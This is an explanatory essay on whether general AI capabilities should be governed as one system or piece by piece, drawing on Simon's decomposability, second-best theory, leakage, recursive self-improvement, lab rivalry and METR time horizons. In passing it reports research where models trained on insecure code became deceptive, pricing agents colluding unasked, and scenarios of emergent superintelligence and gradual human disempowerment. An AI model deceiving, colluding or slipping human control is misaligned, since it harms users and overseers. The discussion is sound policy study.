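# Governing the growth of general AI capabilities as one system or piece by piece

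## What does it mean to govern the growth of AI capabilities as one system?

For most of its history, artificial intelligence in everyday use consisted of separate tools, and a program that read X-rays could not play chess. Developers now build single models that write software, draft contracts and work on research problems in mathematics, and several companies say they want systems that can do most intellectual work. Governments have to decide who may build such systems, who checks them, and who pays when they do harm. Supporters of whole-system governance treat the growth of general AI capabilities as one problem whose parts need to be considered together. Supporters of piecemeal governance want separate rules for different sectors, uses, risks and countries, which lawmakers can revise as they learn.

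### Narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence

Narrow AI is built for a limited purpose. Jerome Glenn (2025), in *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, gives the examples of diagnosing illness and driving a car. General AI, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), can handle new problems across most fields about as well as people can, or better. Superintelligence far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Glenn heads the Millennium Project, a Washington think tank that runs international studies of the future, and has argued for global governance of the transition to AGI since at least 2021.

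The Millennium Project's own definition of AGI, given in *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023), is more demanding. It requires a general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously, and that handles novel and complex problems with strategies at least as good as a human's. The Project's definition of superintelligence is more unusual. It requires an AGI to have become independent of people and to pursue purposes they neither understand nor control, while its abilities keep growing past those of humanity as a whole. A machine that outdid every living scientist but still worked on goals people had set would be a superintelligence by the usual definition but only an AGI by the Project's.

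Other definitions don't require an AGI to edit its own code or act autonomously. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises one by Hendrycks and colleagues, based on a psychological theory of human mental abilities, in which an AGI matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Ethan Mollick, in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, sets the bar at the level of most human experts, but only for intellectual tasks that a person can do at a computer. A model that reasons as well as a good graduate in every subject, but cannot alter its own code and does nothing until someone types a question, is AGI for Hendrycks and colleagues but not for the Millennium Project. It probably falls short for Mollick too, since he requires an expert's skill.

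The boundary between general and narrow AI depends on the definition, and it is hard to see how more testing would settle it. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level", the usual standard, has no fixed reference point because humans differ so much in schooling, culture and available tools. When a research team claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day), researchers largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026). The definition was in dispute again in September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) recounts that Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that announcing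 this without first defining the term only confused the debate. Commercial interest makes agreement harder, because many definitions come from the companies that sell the models, and *Pathways to AGI* (2026) points out that such definitions tend to get mixed up with the features of the company's own product.

Some people doubt that there is a boundary between narrow AI and AGI. Glenn himself, in an earlier paper, *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, described a "gray area" and put DeepMind's Gato in it, a single network that could perform 604 tasks, from captioning images to stacking blocks with a robot arm. Lambert Hogenhout, a data official at the United Nations, told the Millennium Project that AGI would have no single moment of arrival, because people would keep adjusting what they count as merely "smart AI". The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li expected narrow AI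 to grow into AGI one domain at a time. The Project wants international rules in place *before* AGI arrives, but if either Hogenhout or Li is right, there may be no date or event that everyone would recognise as the deadline.

The best models are now very general but very uneven. Mollick tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its launch in autumn 2026. It turned a small keyboard into a game console without public instructions, and when he asked it for a business, it screened 22 ideas and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to start one. He still calls it only "almost" AGI, because it falls well behind people at important parts of many tasks. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. Those are two users' impressions. In *GDPx*,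 Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report that the best model scored 12% on a deliberately hard test across eleven fields, including law, biology and chip design, though this is weak evidence of how well it does ordinary office work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that models' abilities on tasks that feed into AI research are getting harder to measure.

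### What kind of system?

In this debate, "system" means a complex adaptive system, which has many parts that react to one another and change their behaviour, so that the whole behaves in ways no part planned.

Morning traffic is an example of a complex system. If one driver brakes a little too hard, the driver behind brakes harder still, and thirty cars back traffic can come to a standstill, even though there was no accident and nobody wanted to stop. This is emergence, a pattern in the whole that you could not find by inspecting any one car. Traffic also has feedback, which means that an effect alters its own cause. A navigation app sends drivers down a side street, the street fills up, and the app starts sending people elsewhere. This loop dampens the original change, but others amplify it. When a city widens a road, some train passengers switch to driving, the railway can respond to the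 lost passengers by cutting services, and then more people switch. Drivers also adapt by leaving earlier or moving house, so last year's traffic model gradually becomes less accurate.

Supporters of whole-system governance have a similar picture in mind, with AI companies, chip makers, customers, criminals, governments and the AI systems themselves in place of the drivers. The amplifying loop they worry about most is the race between labs, in which each release puts pressure on the next lab to hurry. Glenn cites a warning from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, that people in a race may cut corners and so make future AGI less safe. Glenn also wrote a scenario about harm from emergence. Several AGIs, built by different countries, companies and criminal groups, interact with each other and with people and devices online, and a superintelligence arises from these interactions without anyone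 having designed or noticed it.

The most explicit systems argument in the Project's 2023 report comes from Paul Werbos, formerly of the US National Science Foundation. He argued that new computing hardware, AI and the spread of connected devices together form a nonlinear system, where a small decision can have a very large effect. He compared it to upheavals in the ecologist Robert May's mathematical models of ecosystems, most of which, by his account, ended in species going extinct. This is an analogy, and Werbos gave no model of the AI industry that a reader could use to estimate how small the decisions are or how large the effects. The label "complex adaptive system" doesn't provide one either. Whether parts of a system need to be governed together depends on how strongly they affect each other. A city's roads and libraries both belong to the city, but nobody insists on planning them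 together.

### Three claims in one phrase

People who want AI governed "as one system" may be making any of three claims:

- The parts must be analysed together. Before a government acts on AI and jobs, say, someone should work out what the action would do to cyberattacks, to the race between companies, and to relations with other states.
- One authority should be in charge, worldwide on the more ambitious versions.
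- Rules should attach to general capability rather than to uses. A developer would need permission because of what a model is able to do, whoever ends up using it and whatever for.

The first of these claims does not imply the other two, though it is easy to assume it does. In the traffic example, a city planner can fully accept the first and reject the others. She models the whole road network at once because she knows that a change at one junction moves the jam to another. She can still think that the police should enforce the speed limit, the bus company should write its own timetable and each district should run its own parking. She can also favour rules only on driving, such as speed limits, drink-driving laws and restrictions on where people may drive, with none on how powerful an engine a factory may build.

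Ben Goertzel, who runs the AI company SingularityNET, comes close to the planner's position on AI, though he never puts it in these terms. In answers to the Millennium Project, he described a chain of events in which AGI takes almost everyone's job, rich countries support their own citizens but send little abroad, and poor countries fall into starvation, terrorism and war as a result. That reasoning requires looking at more than one sector at a time. Yet he thought that controlling AGI globally would take "hardcore fascism", and the agreements he favoured between governments were about uses of AI, specifically not using it to kill people or spy on them.

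The other claims are also independent of each other. Hogenhout discussed an international body that would regulate the *use* of AI, which is one authority without capability rules. Conversely, ten countries could each license every model above a certain level of ability without sharing any authority.

Moving from joint analysis to a single authority requires an extra premise, roughly that separate authorities cannot coordinate well enough or fast enough. Moving from joint analysis to capability rules requires a different one, that the danger lies in the model itself, so a regulator who waits for a harmful use will act too late. Both premises are empirical claims, and both are disputed. The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* argues for a global approach on the grounds that an AGI deployed by one actor could affect everyone, for instance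 through financial markets or military deterrence, and that no international framework exists specifically for AGI. These are decent reasons for countries to study the problem jointly and to agree on something, but they don't settle whether to found an agency or what it should license.

Piecemeal governance is the opposite on all three points. Specialists study each field separately, with medical regulators looking at diagnostic software and labour ministries at hiring. Many authorities govern, each within its own remit. Rules apply to what people do with AI, such as lending, policing or surgery, and give the underlying model no special treatment. Francesca Rossi, who led IBM's work on AI ethics, defended much of this in the 2023 report. She doubted that anybody could understand the long-term issues yet, so she preferred to deal with current technology in small steps. She also wanted auditors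 to examine how a system is used and leave research alone, because the same research might show how to make AI safe.

Many people mix the two approaches. An anonymous contributor, retired from the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries) and very worried about extinction, wanted control over whether anyone may develop AGI at all, which is about as strong as a capability rule can be. But the contributor would have started with the United States alone, then added China, then other countries as they caught up, with a universal agreement only at the end.

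### Where the framing came from

On 11 October 2021 Glenn spoke to the OECD's Government Foresight Community, civil servants whose job is to think about possible futures. The three-day online meeting drew about 200 people (The Millennium Project, *OECD Government Foresight Community meeting mini report*, 2021). In *Global Governance of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2021), Glenn argued that governments should begin exploring options for governing AGI at once. Some researchers thought AGI possible in as little as ten years, and negotiating international agreements, designing a governance system and starting it up would probably take at least that long. Glenn held this view despite the objection that early rules would stifle the technology.

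That argument is about timing, and it applies equally well to a dozen agencies or one. Glenn's slides listed seven possible models. One was a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes. Another was entirely piecemeal, dividing the work among existing organisations for telecommunications, trade and intellectual property. The Millennium Project added comments to the list in *Transition from Artificial Narrow (ANI) to Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Governance* (2023). It expected some division of the work to happen but thought this would not be enough to govern every AGI system. It also thought the IAEA model would probably be too static.

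Those comments accompanied Phase 1 of the Project's study, in which the team asked 22 questions of 55 experts and public figures from the United States, China, Britain, Canada, the European Union and Russia. The team introduced the subject as possibly the hardest management question humanity has ever faced. The Project's steering committee chose whom to include, and contributors answered only the questions they liked. For some of the most famous, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, the team collected statements already online. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, paid for part of the work. The answers are good evidence of how widely informed people differed in 2023, but because Phase 1 was not a poll, they don't show how common each view was.

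The contributors differed a great deal. The first question asked how today's narrow AI might develop into AGI. The retired OECD contributor thought that enlarging existing models alone might produce it within one to five years. Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, expected the missing ideas to take at least a decade to emerge and perhaps another decade to work at scale. Pedro Domingos, of the University of Washington, doubted that current methods would lead to AGI at all.

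Two further questions were about how rival countries could cooperate and what options existed for governing AGI. Marcus feared that 193 jurisdictions would each write their own rules and require models trained to fit them, and he wanted a global organisation modelled on the IAEA. A contributor from the Russian Academy of Science saw no real possibility of a global governance model and expected several regional ones with a lot in common. David Kelley, of the AGI Laboratory, wanted no regulation.

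When asked how governance itself could go wrong, the Russian contributor warned that whoever led the race could quietly design a global regime to keep everyone else behind. The retired OECD contributor, who had argued for sweeping enforcement powers, said the greatest risk was that someone would take over those powers and abuse them.

The study continued with a wider survey and a set of scenarios, and Glenn later chaired an expert panel on AGI for the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly. The Millennium Project's *Global AGI governance and the synthetic society* (2026) summarises an interview recorded in July 2026, in which he argued that signs of emerging superintelligence are already visible and that the time to act may be running out. By his Project's definition, these would be signs of AI moving beyond human understanding and control, which is different from AI scoring very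 well on tests and more alarming.

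## Do the parts interact too strongly to be governed separately?

Separate rules for AI in medicine, banking and weapons make sense if those fields affect each other only slightly. In the early 1960s Herbert Simon, an economist and early AI researcher, worked out a fairly exact test for whether the parts of a system interact that weakly.

### Simon's test

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Each cubicle starts at its own temperature. After a few hours, temperatures within each room have evened out, but one room may still be much warmer than the next. After a few days, the whole building is at nearly the same temperature. The example comes from a 1961 paper by Simon and Albert Ando.

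A system like this building is *nearly decomposable*, meaning that its parts affect one another much more weakly than the pieces inside each part affect one another. Simon concluded that each part of such a system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and that in the long run the others affect it only in aggregate. Someone predicting the temperature of a room therefore needs to know roughly how warm the room next door is, but not how warm each of its cubicles is.

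To check whether a system is nearly decomposable, you write down how fast heat flows between every pair of cubicles and arrange the numbers in a grid, with cubicles from the same room side by side. If it is, the large numbers all fall in blocks along the diagonal, one per room, and the numbers outside the blocks are tiny. How tiny they must be depends on how good an approximation you need. For AI regulators, the rooms would be fields such as medicine and banking. If the grid has clear blocks, the medical regulator can work on its own and check a few summary figures from banking once a year.

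Simon thought that the parts of organisations and many natural systems are nearly independent, although this is true of very few of the systems one could imagine. He mentioned household consumption as an exception. The price of most goods depends mainly on a few other goods, but household consumption has strong links to most of the economy, so economists have to treat it differently. A frontier model that hospitals, banks and armies all use looks more like household consumption than like a typical industry.

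The strength of the links between problems matters a great deal. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI-assisted hacking and AI-assisted fraud each start with a harm score of 100. Each has its own regulator, which would shrink the problem by 10% a year if the other problem didn't affect it. After ten years, both scores would be down to 35. But stolen passwords help fraudsters, and the proceeds of fraud pay for hacking. If each problem adds 2% of its own size to the other every year, both scores are multiplied by 0.9 + 0.02 = 0.92 a year and fall to 43 after ten years. If each adds 15%, the factor is 1.05 and both scores rise to 163. The regulators are equally effective in every case, but in the last one each would see its own problem growing and would probably conclude from its own records that its rules had failed.

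With two problems, the links become dangerous at 10%. With six, 2% is enough, because each problem receives 2% from each of the other five, and 0.9 + 5 × 0.02 = 1. The problems then stop shrinking, even though an official who examined any one link would reasonably call it negligible. The combined effect of weak links seems to deserve more attention than it gets, since the usual argument for whole-system governance points to a single dramatic link.

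The direction of the links also matters, because the problems keep growing only if the links form a loop. If hacking adds 15% to fraud but fraud adds nothing to hacking, fraud rises for a few years, to about 9% above where it began, and then both problems shrink.

Even a strong loop doesn't require a single authority. In the 15% case, if only the hacking regulator improves, cutting its problem by 30% a year instead of 10%, both problems shrink again, though only by about 2% a year in the long run. Banks could also weaken the link by making stolen passwords less useful, but somebody has to know that the link exists.

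*Simon on complexity* (2013) argues that Simon's account is incomplete because he never took up the theory of complex adaptive systems. This is a problem when applying his test to AI, because companies can change the boundaries between parts, while the walls in the building example stay fixed. For instance, a supplier of hospital software that replaces its own narrow program with a frontier model connects the hospital to every other customer of that model, perhaps without telling the medical regulator. A finding that two fields interact only weakly can therefore go out of date.

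### Fixing one fault while others remain

In 1956, Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved a related result in economics, called the theory of second best. Once something prevents an economy from meeting one of the conditions for efficiency, meeting the remaining conditions is in general no longer desirable. Before 1956, according to The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2008), most economists thought it sensible to fix whatever they could. For example, if prices ought to equal the cost of producing one more unit, they thought a government should bring prices into line wherever it could.

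Lipsey's *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (2012) gives a numerical example with three goods that consumers value equally. The government taxes one good at 10% and can't remove that tax. It also taxes a second good. Lipsey calculates that abolishing this second tax, as textbooks advise, makes people worse off if it was below 9.6%. If the tax on the first good is 100%, abolishing any tax of up to 61% on the second does harm. With both taxes in place, people buy too little of both goods, but at least they buy them in sensible proportions to each other. Abolishing the second tax shifts their spending to that good from the one still taxed, which they were already buying too little of. The best tax on the second good is about 4.6% when the first is taxed at 10%, and 26% when the first is taxed at 100%.

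The same thing could happen with AI companies. Suppose one company is careful, its main rival is careless, and the government can regulate only the careful one. A six-month delay for safety testing might be an excellent rule for both companies, but applying it only to the careful one could let its rival take over the market. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* separates the theorem's mathematics from its economic interpretation and extends it to the choice of moral and political principles, so there is some precedent for using it outside markets.

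The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1977 that this doesn't make piecemeal policy hopeless. He thought a government that doesn't know in which direction the other faults push the ideal policy may as well follow the textbook rule. The damage grows faster the further policy strays from the ideal, so a blind move away from the rule would lose more on average than it gained. Lipsey replies that real governments never start from the textbook position, so this reasoning favours staying wherever they are. He also doubts that damage keeps growing faster. Once a tax on peanuts is high enough to stop people buying them, raising it further does no more damage. Without that assumption, there is no general presumption in favour of any policy, including leaving things alone.

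Supporters of whole-system governance sometimes use arguments of this kind against piecemeal rules, but the theory of second best gives little support to their own approach either. Finding the right policy requires specific knowledge of how one market affects the others. A world AI agency without that knowledge could make the same mistake as a national one, in more places at once.

### A rule that moves the risk abroad

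Leakage is the share of an activity that moves elsewhere when one place restricts it, and it can make a sensible local rule harmful. Suppose companies in country A do 100 units of risky AI work, each with an expected harm of 1, for a total of 100. A new rule stops 40 of those units, but 70% of them, or 28 units, move to country B, where oversight is poor and each unit has an expected harm of 2. The total expected harm rises to 116, with 60 from country A and 56 from the work that moved to country B.

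How much leakage can the rule stand? Every unit that A stops saves the risk it carried in A. A fraction *L* of those units reappears in B, each with B's risk. The rule breaks even when *L* × (risk in B) = (risk in A), or

*L* = risk in A ÷ risk in B.

Here the break-even share is 1 ÷ 2, or 50%, whether A stops 4 units or 90. If work in B were only slightly riskier, at 1.2, the rule would still help as long as less than 83% of the work moved. If B were safer than A, leakage could never make the rule backfire.

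The formula assumes that the rule does nothing for the work that stays. If the rule also cuts the risk from the remaining 60 units by more than about a quarter, total risk falls below 100 even with 70% leakage. Where the harm falls also matters. If it stays in the country where the work takes place, A's own risk has dropped from 100 to 60, and its voters may be happy with the rule even though it has made the world more dangerous. But if an accident in B can hurt people in A, those voters are wrong to think they are that much safer.

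Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that AI rules often work like this. When a government regulates certain applications or technical features, companies can split up a product, rebrand it to stay below a threshold, or shift the risk to customers whom nobody is watching. Harm then falls in the regulator's figures and rises elsewhere. This is a plausible account of how companies respond to incentives, but Paz describes a general tendency without giving a leakage rate, which determines whether a rule reduces risk overall. A rule that moves 20% of the work to an equally risky place still removes 80% of the risk it targeted. Measured leakage rates for AI rules are hard to find, so claims that national rules must backfire, or that they can't, rest on guesses about the leakage rate, *L*.

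### One model in many places

A program that reads scans and a program that approves loans, built by different teams, will usually fail in different ways and at different times. If both run on the same frontier model, a fault in the model can appear in both. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) see this as a weakness of how the industry now works. Training a large model is expensive, so companies train one and adapt it to many jobs, and the adapted versions inherit its defects. They cite research in which models that wrote insecure code also tended to give malicious advice and behave deceptively in unrelated conversations, and findings that one type of attack can work against different models with a similar design.

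There is experimental evidence that faults carry over from one use to another. How often a fault that matters in a hospital also matters in a bank is a separate question. Kolt and colleagues base their argument about the size of the danger on analogies with power grids and financial markets.

The link between a general model and the sectors that use it runs mostly one way. A bad model harms the hospitals and banks that use it, but a hospital's mistake doesn't make the model worse. Somebody needs to collect fault reports from every sector and be able to get the model corrected. A medical regulator can't do that alone, but it can still write the rules on who must check a scan.

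Kolt and colleagues describe some possible feedback loops. Developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote, so errors could build up over generations. This kind of training can make models worse in some circumstances, but it was also central to building DeepSeek R1, one of the early models that reason step by step before they answer, so it isn't clear that the loop does more harm than good. A loop could also be physical. If AI controls the water supply that cools the data centre it runs on, a failure in one could lead to a failure in the other. That risk is a reason to keep a manual valve, but it has little bearing on whether the same people should regulate water and lending.

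### AI that speeds up AI research

AI models now write code and run experiments that help produce the next models. This feedback loop has more figures behind it than any other in the debate, and many of them come from the companies. Anthropic's staff estimated in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. The company also reported that the code each engineer added per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In its comparison of research decisions, its Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run its own coding models grew 100-fold in six months.

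None of these figures directly shows whether the loop is strong enough to keep itself going. Producing eight times as much code does not mean making eight times as much progress. A share that grew 100-fold must have started at 1% or less, and OpenAI's statement doesn't specify the starting share.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to work that out. They ask whether progress would still speed up if the companies stopped adding researchers and computing power. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration*, and they measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score for comparing models across many tests. Their reasoning goes like this:

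1. A model that scores one point higher makes research somewhat more productive. Call the gain *x* per cent.
2. More productive research finds better algorithms, which reach the same ability with less computing. In recent years research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled annually, so *x* per cent more effort should eventually yield about *x* per cent more efficiency.
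3. An efficiency gain of about 15% is worth one more point on the index.

If *x* is 15 or more, each extra point leads to at least one more, and progress accelerates without outside help. If *x* is less, each round of improvement produces a smaller one and the effect dies away. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic has reached the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research at least 15% more productive.

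Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the speed-up engineers get from AI probably grew by less than 15% a point on average. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. An average of 15% a point would require a roughly ninefold gain over those 16 points. A fourfold gain would be about 9% a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate. A survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which works out to only about 2% to 4% a point.

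This is not very reassuring, because 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight of the 16 points, it would be about 19% a point over that stretch, which is above the 15% threshold. The calculation also leaves out money. Better models bring in revenue, which buys chips, which are used to make better models. In the fuller version of their theory, the research loop and the loops through money add together, much like the six weak links in the invented example. At 9% a point, the research loop supplies about 0.6 of what is needed to reach the threshold, so the loops through money would have to supply the other 0.4. Cunningham and colleagues expect those loops to be slower but don't estimate them.

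*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that feedback doesn't imply runaway growth, since energy, data, hardware and the time that experiments take may all limit it. Some improvements also have a ceiling. Software that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can at most double that. Politics can slow growth too. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. Such opposition is part of the system, although discussions of AI as one system often assume that every interaction makes things worse.

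AI might get much better at tasks with a quick, clear check on the answer, such as making code run faster, without getting much better at running a school or treating patients. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow kind of acceleration is more likely in the near term. In Simon's terms, the AI labs would then be a room that heats up very quickly but is fairly well insulated from the others. A government could watch the labs closely and leave schools and clinics to their current regulators, as long as progress in the labs had little effect on them.

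### Competition between companies and between states

Rivalry connects the labs. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper, treats AI development as a social dilemma, a situation in which everyone acts sensibly yet ends up worse off. This requires several independent actors, each of which harms the others by pressing ahead. Each must do better by pressing ahead than by holding back, whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if all held back. There must also be no one who can enforce an agreement. Dasdan argues that AI companies and states meet all these conditions, and that coordinating them is harder than controlling nuclear weapons was.

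Most of this is easy to accept, but it is doubtful that pressing ahead is a company's best choice *whatever* the others do. If a company would prefer to slow down once it was sure its rivals had, it needs good inspections and a credible promise, which are much easier to provide than a world government. Dasdan's main evidence that competition overrides restraint is the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. But armies already at war have far stronger reasons to escalate than two software companies do, or even two rival governments at peace.

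Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, combines competition and the research loop. He gives each lab a number that compares how much its AI helps its own research with how quickly further research is getting harder. If the number is above 1, improvements build on themselves. He then adds what each lab learns from the others through published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs. The mathematics is the same as in the hacking and fraud example, so every lab can be below 1 on its own while the group as a whole is above it.

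Burtsev compares three imaginary worlds. In one, secretive labs share little, and the leading lab is at exactly 1. In another, three open labs are each below 1 but learn a lot from one another. In the third, rival blocs spend heavily but share less, and slowly. The rival blocs reach AGI first, after about 9 years. The open labs take nearly 10 years but then need only 2.8 more to reach superintelligence, compared with about 4.5 for the blocs and 6.1 for the secretive labs. Burtsev chose the settings for illustration, so the dates can't be used as forecasts.

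The mechanism is still worth taking seriously. In Burtsev's basic model, spending more speeds up a lab's progress without pushing it past the threshold, whereas sharing more can push the whole group past it. A regulator that asked each company whether its own research loop sustained itself could get an honest "no" from all of them and miss that the group had passed the threshold. Labs also share what they learn about safety, so it would be odd to conclude that they should stop sharing. Nobody has measured how much one lab's progress depends on another's, which Burtsev lists among the things researchers would need to estimate.

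### AI agents that act on one another

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, such as booking travel or trading shares. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides what can go wrong between agents into failures to coordinate, conflict, and collusion. If two self-driving cars from different makers each wait at a junction for the other to go, they have failed to coordinate, even though both work as designed. Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high together are colluding, even if no one at either company asked them to. In both cases, a regulator could test each product separately and pass it.

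Simon's paper gives a reason to expect this link to strengthen. He thought social systems divide into parts so neatly because people can carry on only one conversation at a time, and nobody can be a friend to thousands. Those limits keep most human contact inside the family or the department. But a company can run thousands of copies of an AI agent, and each copy can exchange messages with agents anywhere. Whether the copies communicate mostly within their own group depends on how companies set them up, and companies may have good commercial reasons to let them communicate more widely.

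Much of the evidence so far comes from small experiments and older automated systems. Kolt and colleagues give the example of programs that predict house prices. The predictions influence what people pay, and the programs then use those prices to make their next predictions. The agent incidents of 2026 show that agents can also act together in ways their developers never intended, but a few incidents aren't enough to measure how strong the effect is in ordinary use. For now it makes sense to ask where agents interact. Trading agents interact in markets, where financial regulators already know how to suspend trading. An agent that sorts one clinic's appointments and can't contact other agents needs no special treatment on this account.

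### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) make the broadest version of the interaction argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They worry that people could lose influence slowly, without a dramatic machine takeover. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs people to make it and pass it on. This dependence gives ordinary people some power even where formal rights are weak. If AI does more of the work in each area, the dependence fades.

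The argument depends on the areas affecting one another. If companies replace many of their workers with AI, the government gets more of its revenue from the owners of AI and less from wages, so it has more reason to listen to the owners. The owners can also pay for media that make the change look natural, and voters who see it that way may not object to the next step. A labour ministry, an election authority and a media regulator might each see a small change in its own field and decide that it can wait. This is the same problem as in the case of the six weak links, and if Kulveit and colleagues are right, it is a serious failure of piecemeal governance.

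One could reasonably object that people would still have votes, property and courts, and could use AI to understand what was happening and defend their interests. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that votes and courts have worked partly because governments needed people's cooperation, so they can't be guaranteed to protect people once that need is gone. It's hard to say who is right. A lot depends on whether a country that deliberately kept people in important roles would fall behind countries that didn't.

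There is little sign that the process has got far through the economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Their answers are evidence against strong effects today, but only weak evidence against a prediction about what happens after AI can do most jobs. The links from jobs to politics to culture and back are even harder to assess, because the argument includes no estimate of how strong any of them is.

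### What separate regulators can still handle

Of these links, only the research loop has even a rough estimate of its strength. For shared models, experiments show that faults carry over. For competition, agents and gradual disempowerment, there are mostly arguments, some of them good. Nobody can yet fill in Simon's grid for AI, so a government has to decide case by case whether a problem is separate enough to govern on its own.

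Regulators can plainly govern some AI systems separately. Kolt and colleagues think that systems in closed settings, or with few connections to other systems, probably pose less severe risks. A program that checks X-rays in one hospital, runs on its own model and passes its results to a doctor can do real harm, but mostly within that hospital. It doesn't speed up AI research or provoke a rival lab, and the hospital can't easily send its patients to a country with looser rules. The medical regulator can treat a fault in the program much as it treats a faulty scanner.

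Hiring software is a harder case for separate governance. If every employer in a town uses its own program, a biased program shuts an applicant out of one job, and existing employment law is adequate. If they all use the same model, it may reject the applicant everywhere for the same bad reason, while each employer's records show only one ordinary rejection. Employment lawyers can still decide what counts as unfair, but they would need to know which employers use which model and how often each model rejects people. This is the kind of summary information Simon thought was needed about the other rooms in a building, and regulators could share it without merging.

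## Is this transition harder to manage than earlier ones?

The Millennium Project wrote in *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) that governing AGI "could be the most complex, difficult management problem humanity has ever faced." Stuart Russell quoted the sentence in his endorsement on the cover and added that creating AGI without first solving the problem would be a fatal mistake for civilisation. These warnings are about AGI, not tools like hiring software, which regulators may be able to deal with by sharing a few figures.

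The Project put twelve questions to an international panel for this work, but none was about whether governing AGI would be harder than, say, preventing nuclear war. The sentence is the team's own hedged judgement. Russell's addition is about how bad failure would be, which is separate from how hard the task is. Disinfecting drinking water, for example, is not very difficult for most cities, even though a city that stopped doing it could lose thousands of people.

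The claim is easier to test in parts. AI could be unusually hard to manage because:

- it improves quickly;
- many independent companies and states build or use it;
- the same model can do useful and dangerous work;
- new abilities can appear without anyone expecting them;
- outsiders struggle to check who is keeping to the rules;
- some mistakes are permanent;
- regulators need help from the companies, and perhaps from AI itself, to do their job.

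### Speed

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act on 21 April 2021. The Act's first duties for developers of general-purpose models, the category that includes frontier models, took effect on 2 August 2025, a little over 51 months later, and the models had changed a great deal by then.

METR measures this kind of change with a *time horizon*. It pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It gives the same tasks to a model and works out how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds about half the time. A model with a three-hour horizon can't necessarily work alone for three hours, and it usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person.

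METR estimated that the length of tasks the best models could handle doubled every 207 days between 2019 and 2025. The AI Act took 1,564 days to go from proposal to first duties, which is about 7.56 doublings at that rate. Over that period, the tasks that models could handle would have become about 190 times longer, equivalent to going from one minute to just over three hours.

Newer estimates show faster growth. METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January and found a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, although the figure for the whole period since 2019 was still about 196 days. At 131 days per doubling, growth would be roughly 4,000-fold in the time it took to bring in the AI Act. At 89 days it would be about 200,000-fold, but that isn't a sensible estimate, because it extends a rate from about two years over more than four. Direct measurements are a better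 guide, and they put GPT-4, from March 2023, at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 214 minutes, a 61-fold increase in 29 months.

All of these figures depend on which tasks METR includes. Before it changed the tasks and retested some of the models, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that should take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Its best estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a plausible range from under three hours to over twelve.

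One of the measure's main developers gave further warnings in a METR (2026) note published the same month. Horizons for visual computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because models perceive screens badly. A 50% success rate is of little use in a job that needs 98%. A small change in the trend's assumed upward curve can move one forecast of the first AI to automate coding from 2028 to 2050. The developer still supported the long-run estimate of one doubling every six to seven months.

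In March, METR (2026) reported that other reasonable ways of fitting the curve would lower recent time-horizon estimates by up to 35%. METR had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. By May, its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that any value above 16 hours was unreliable.

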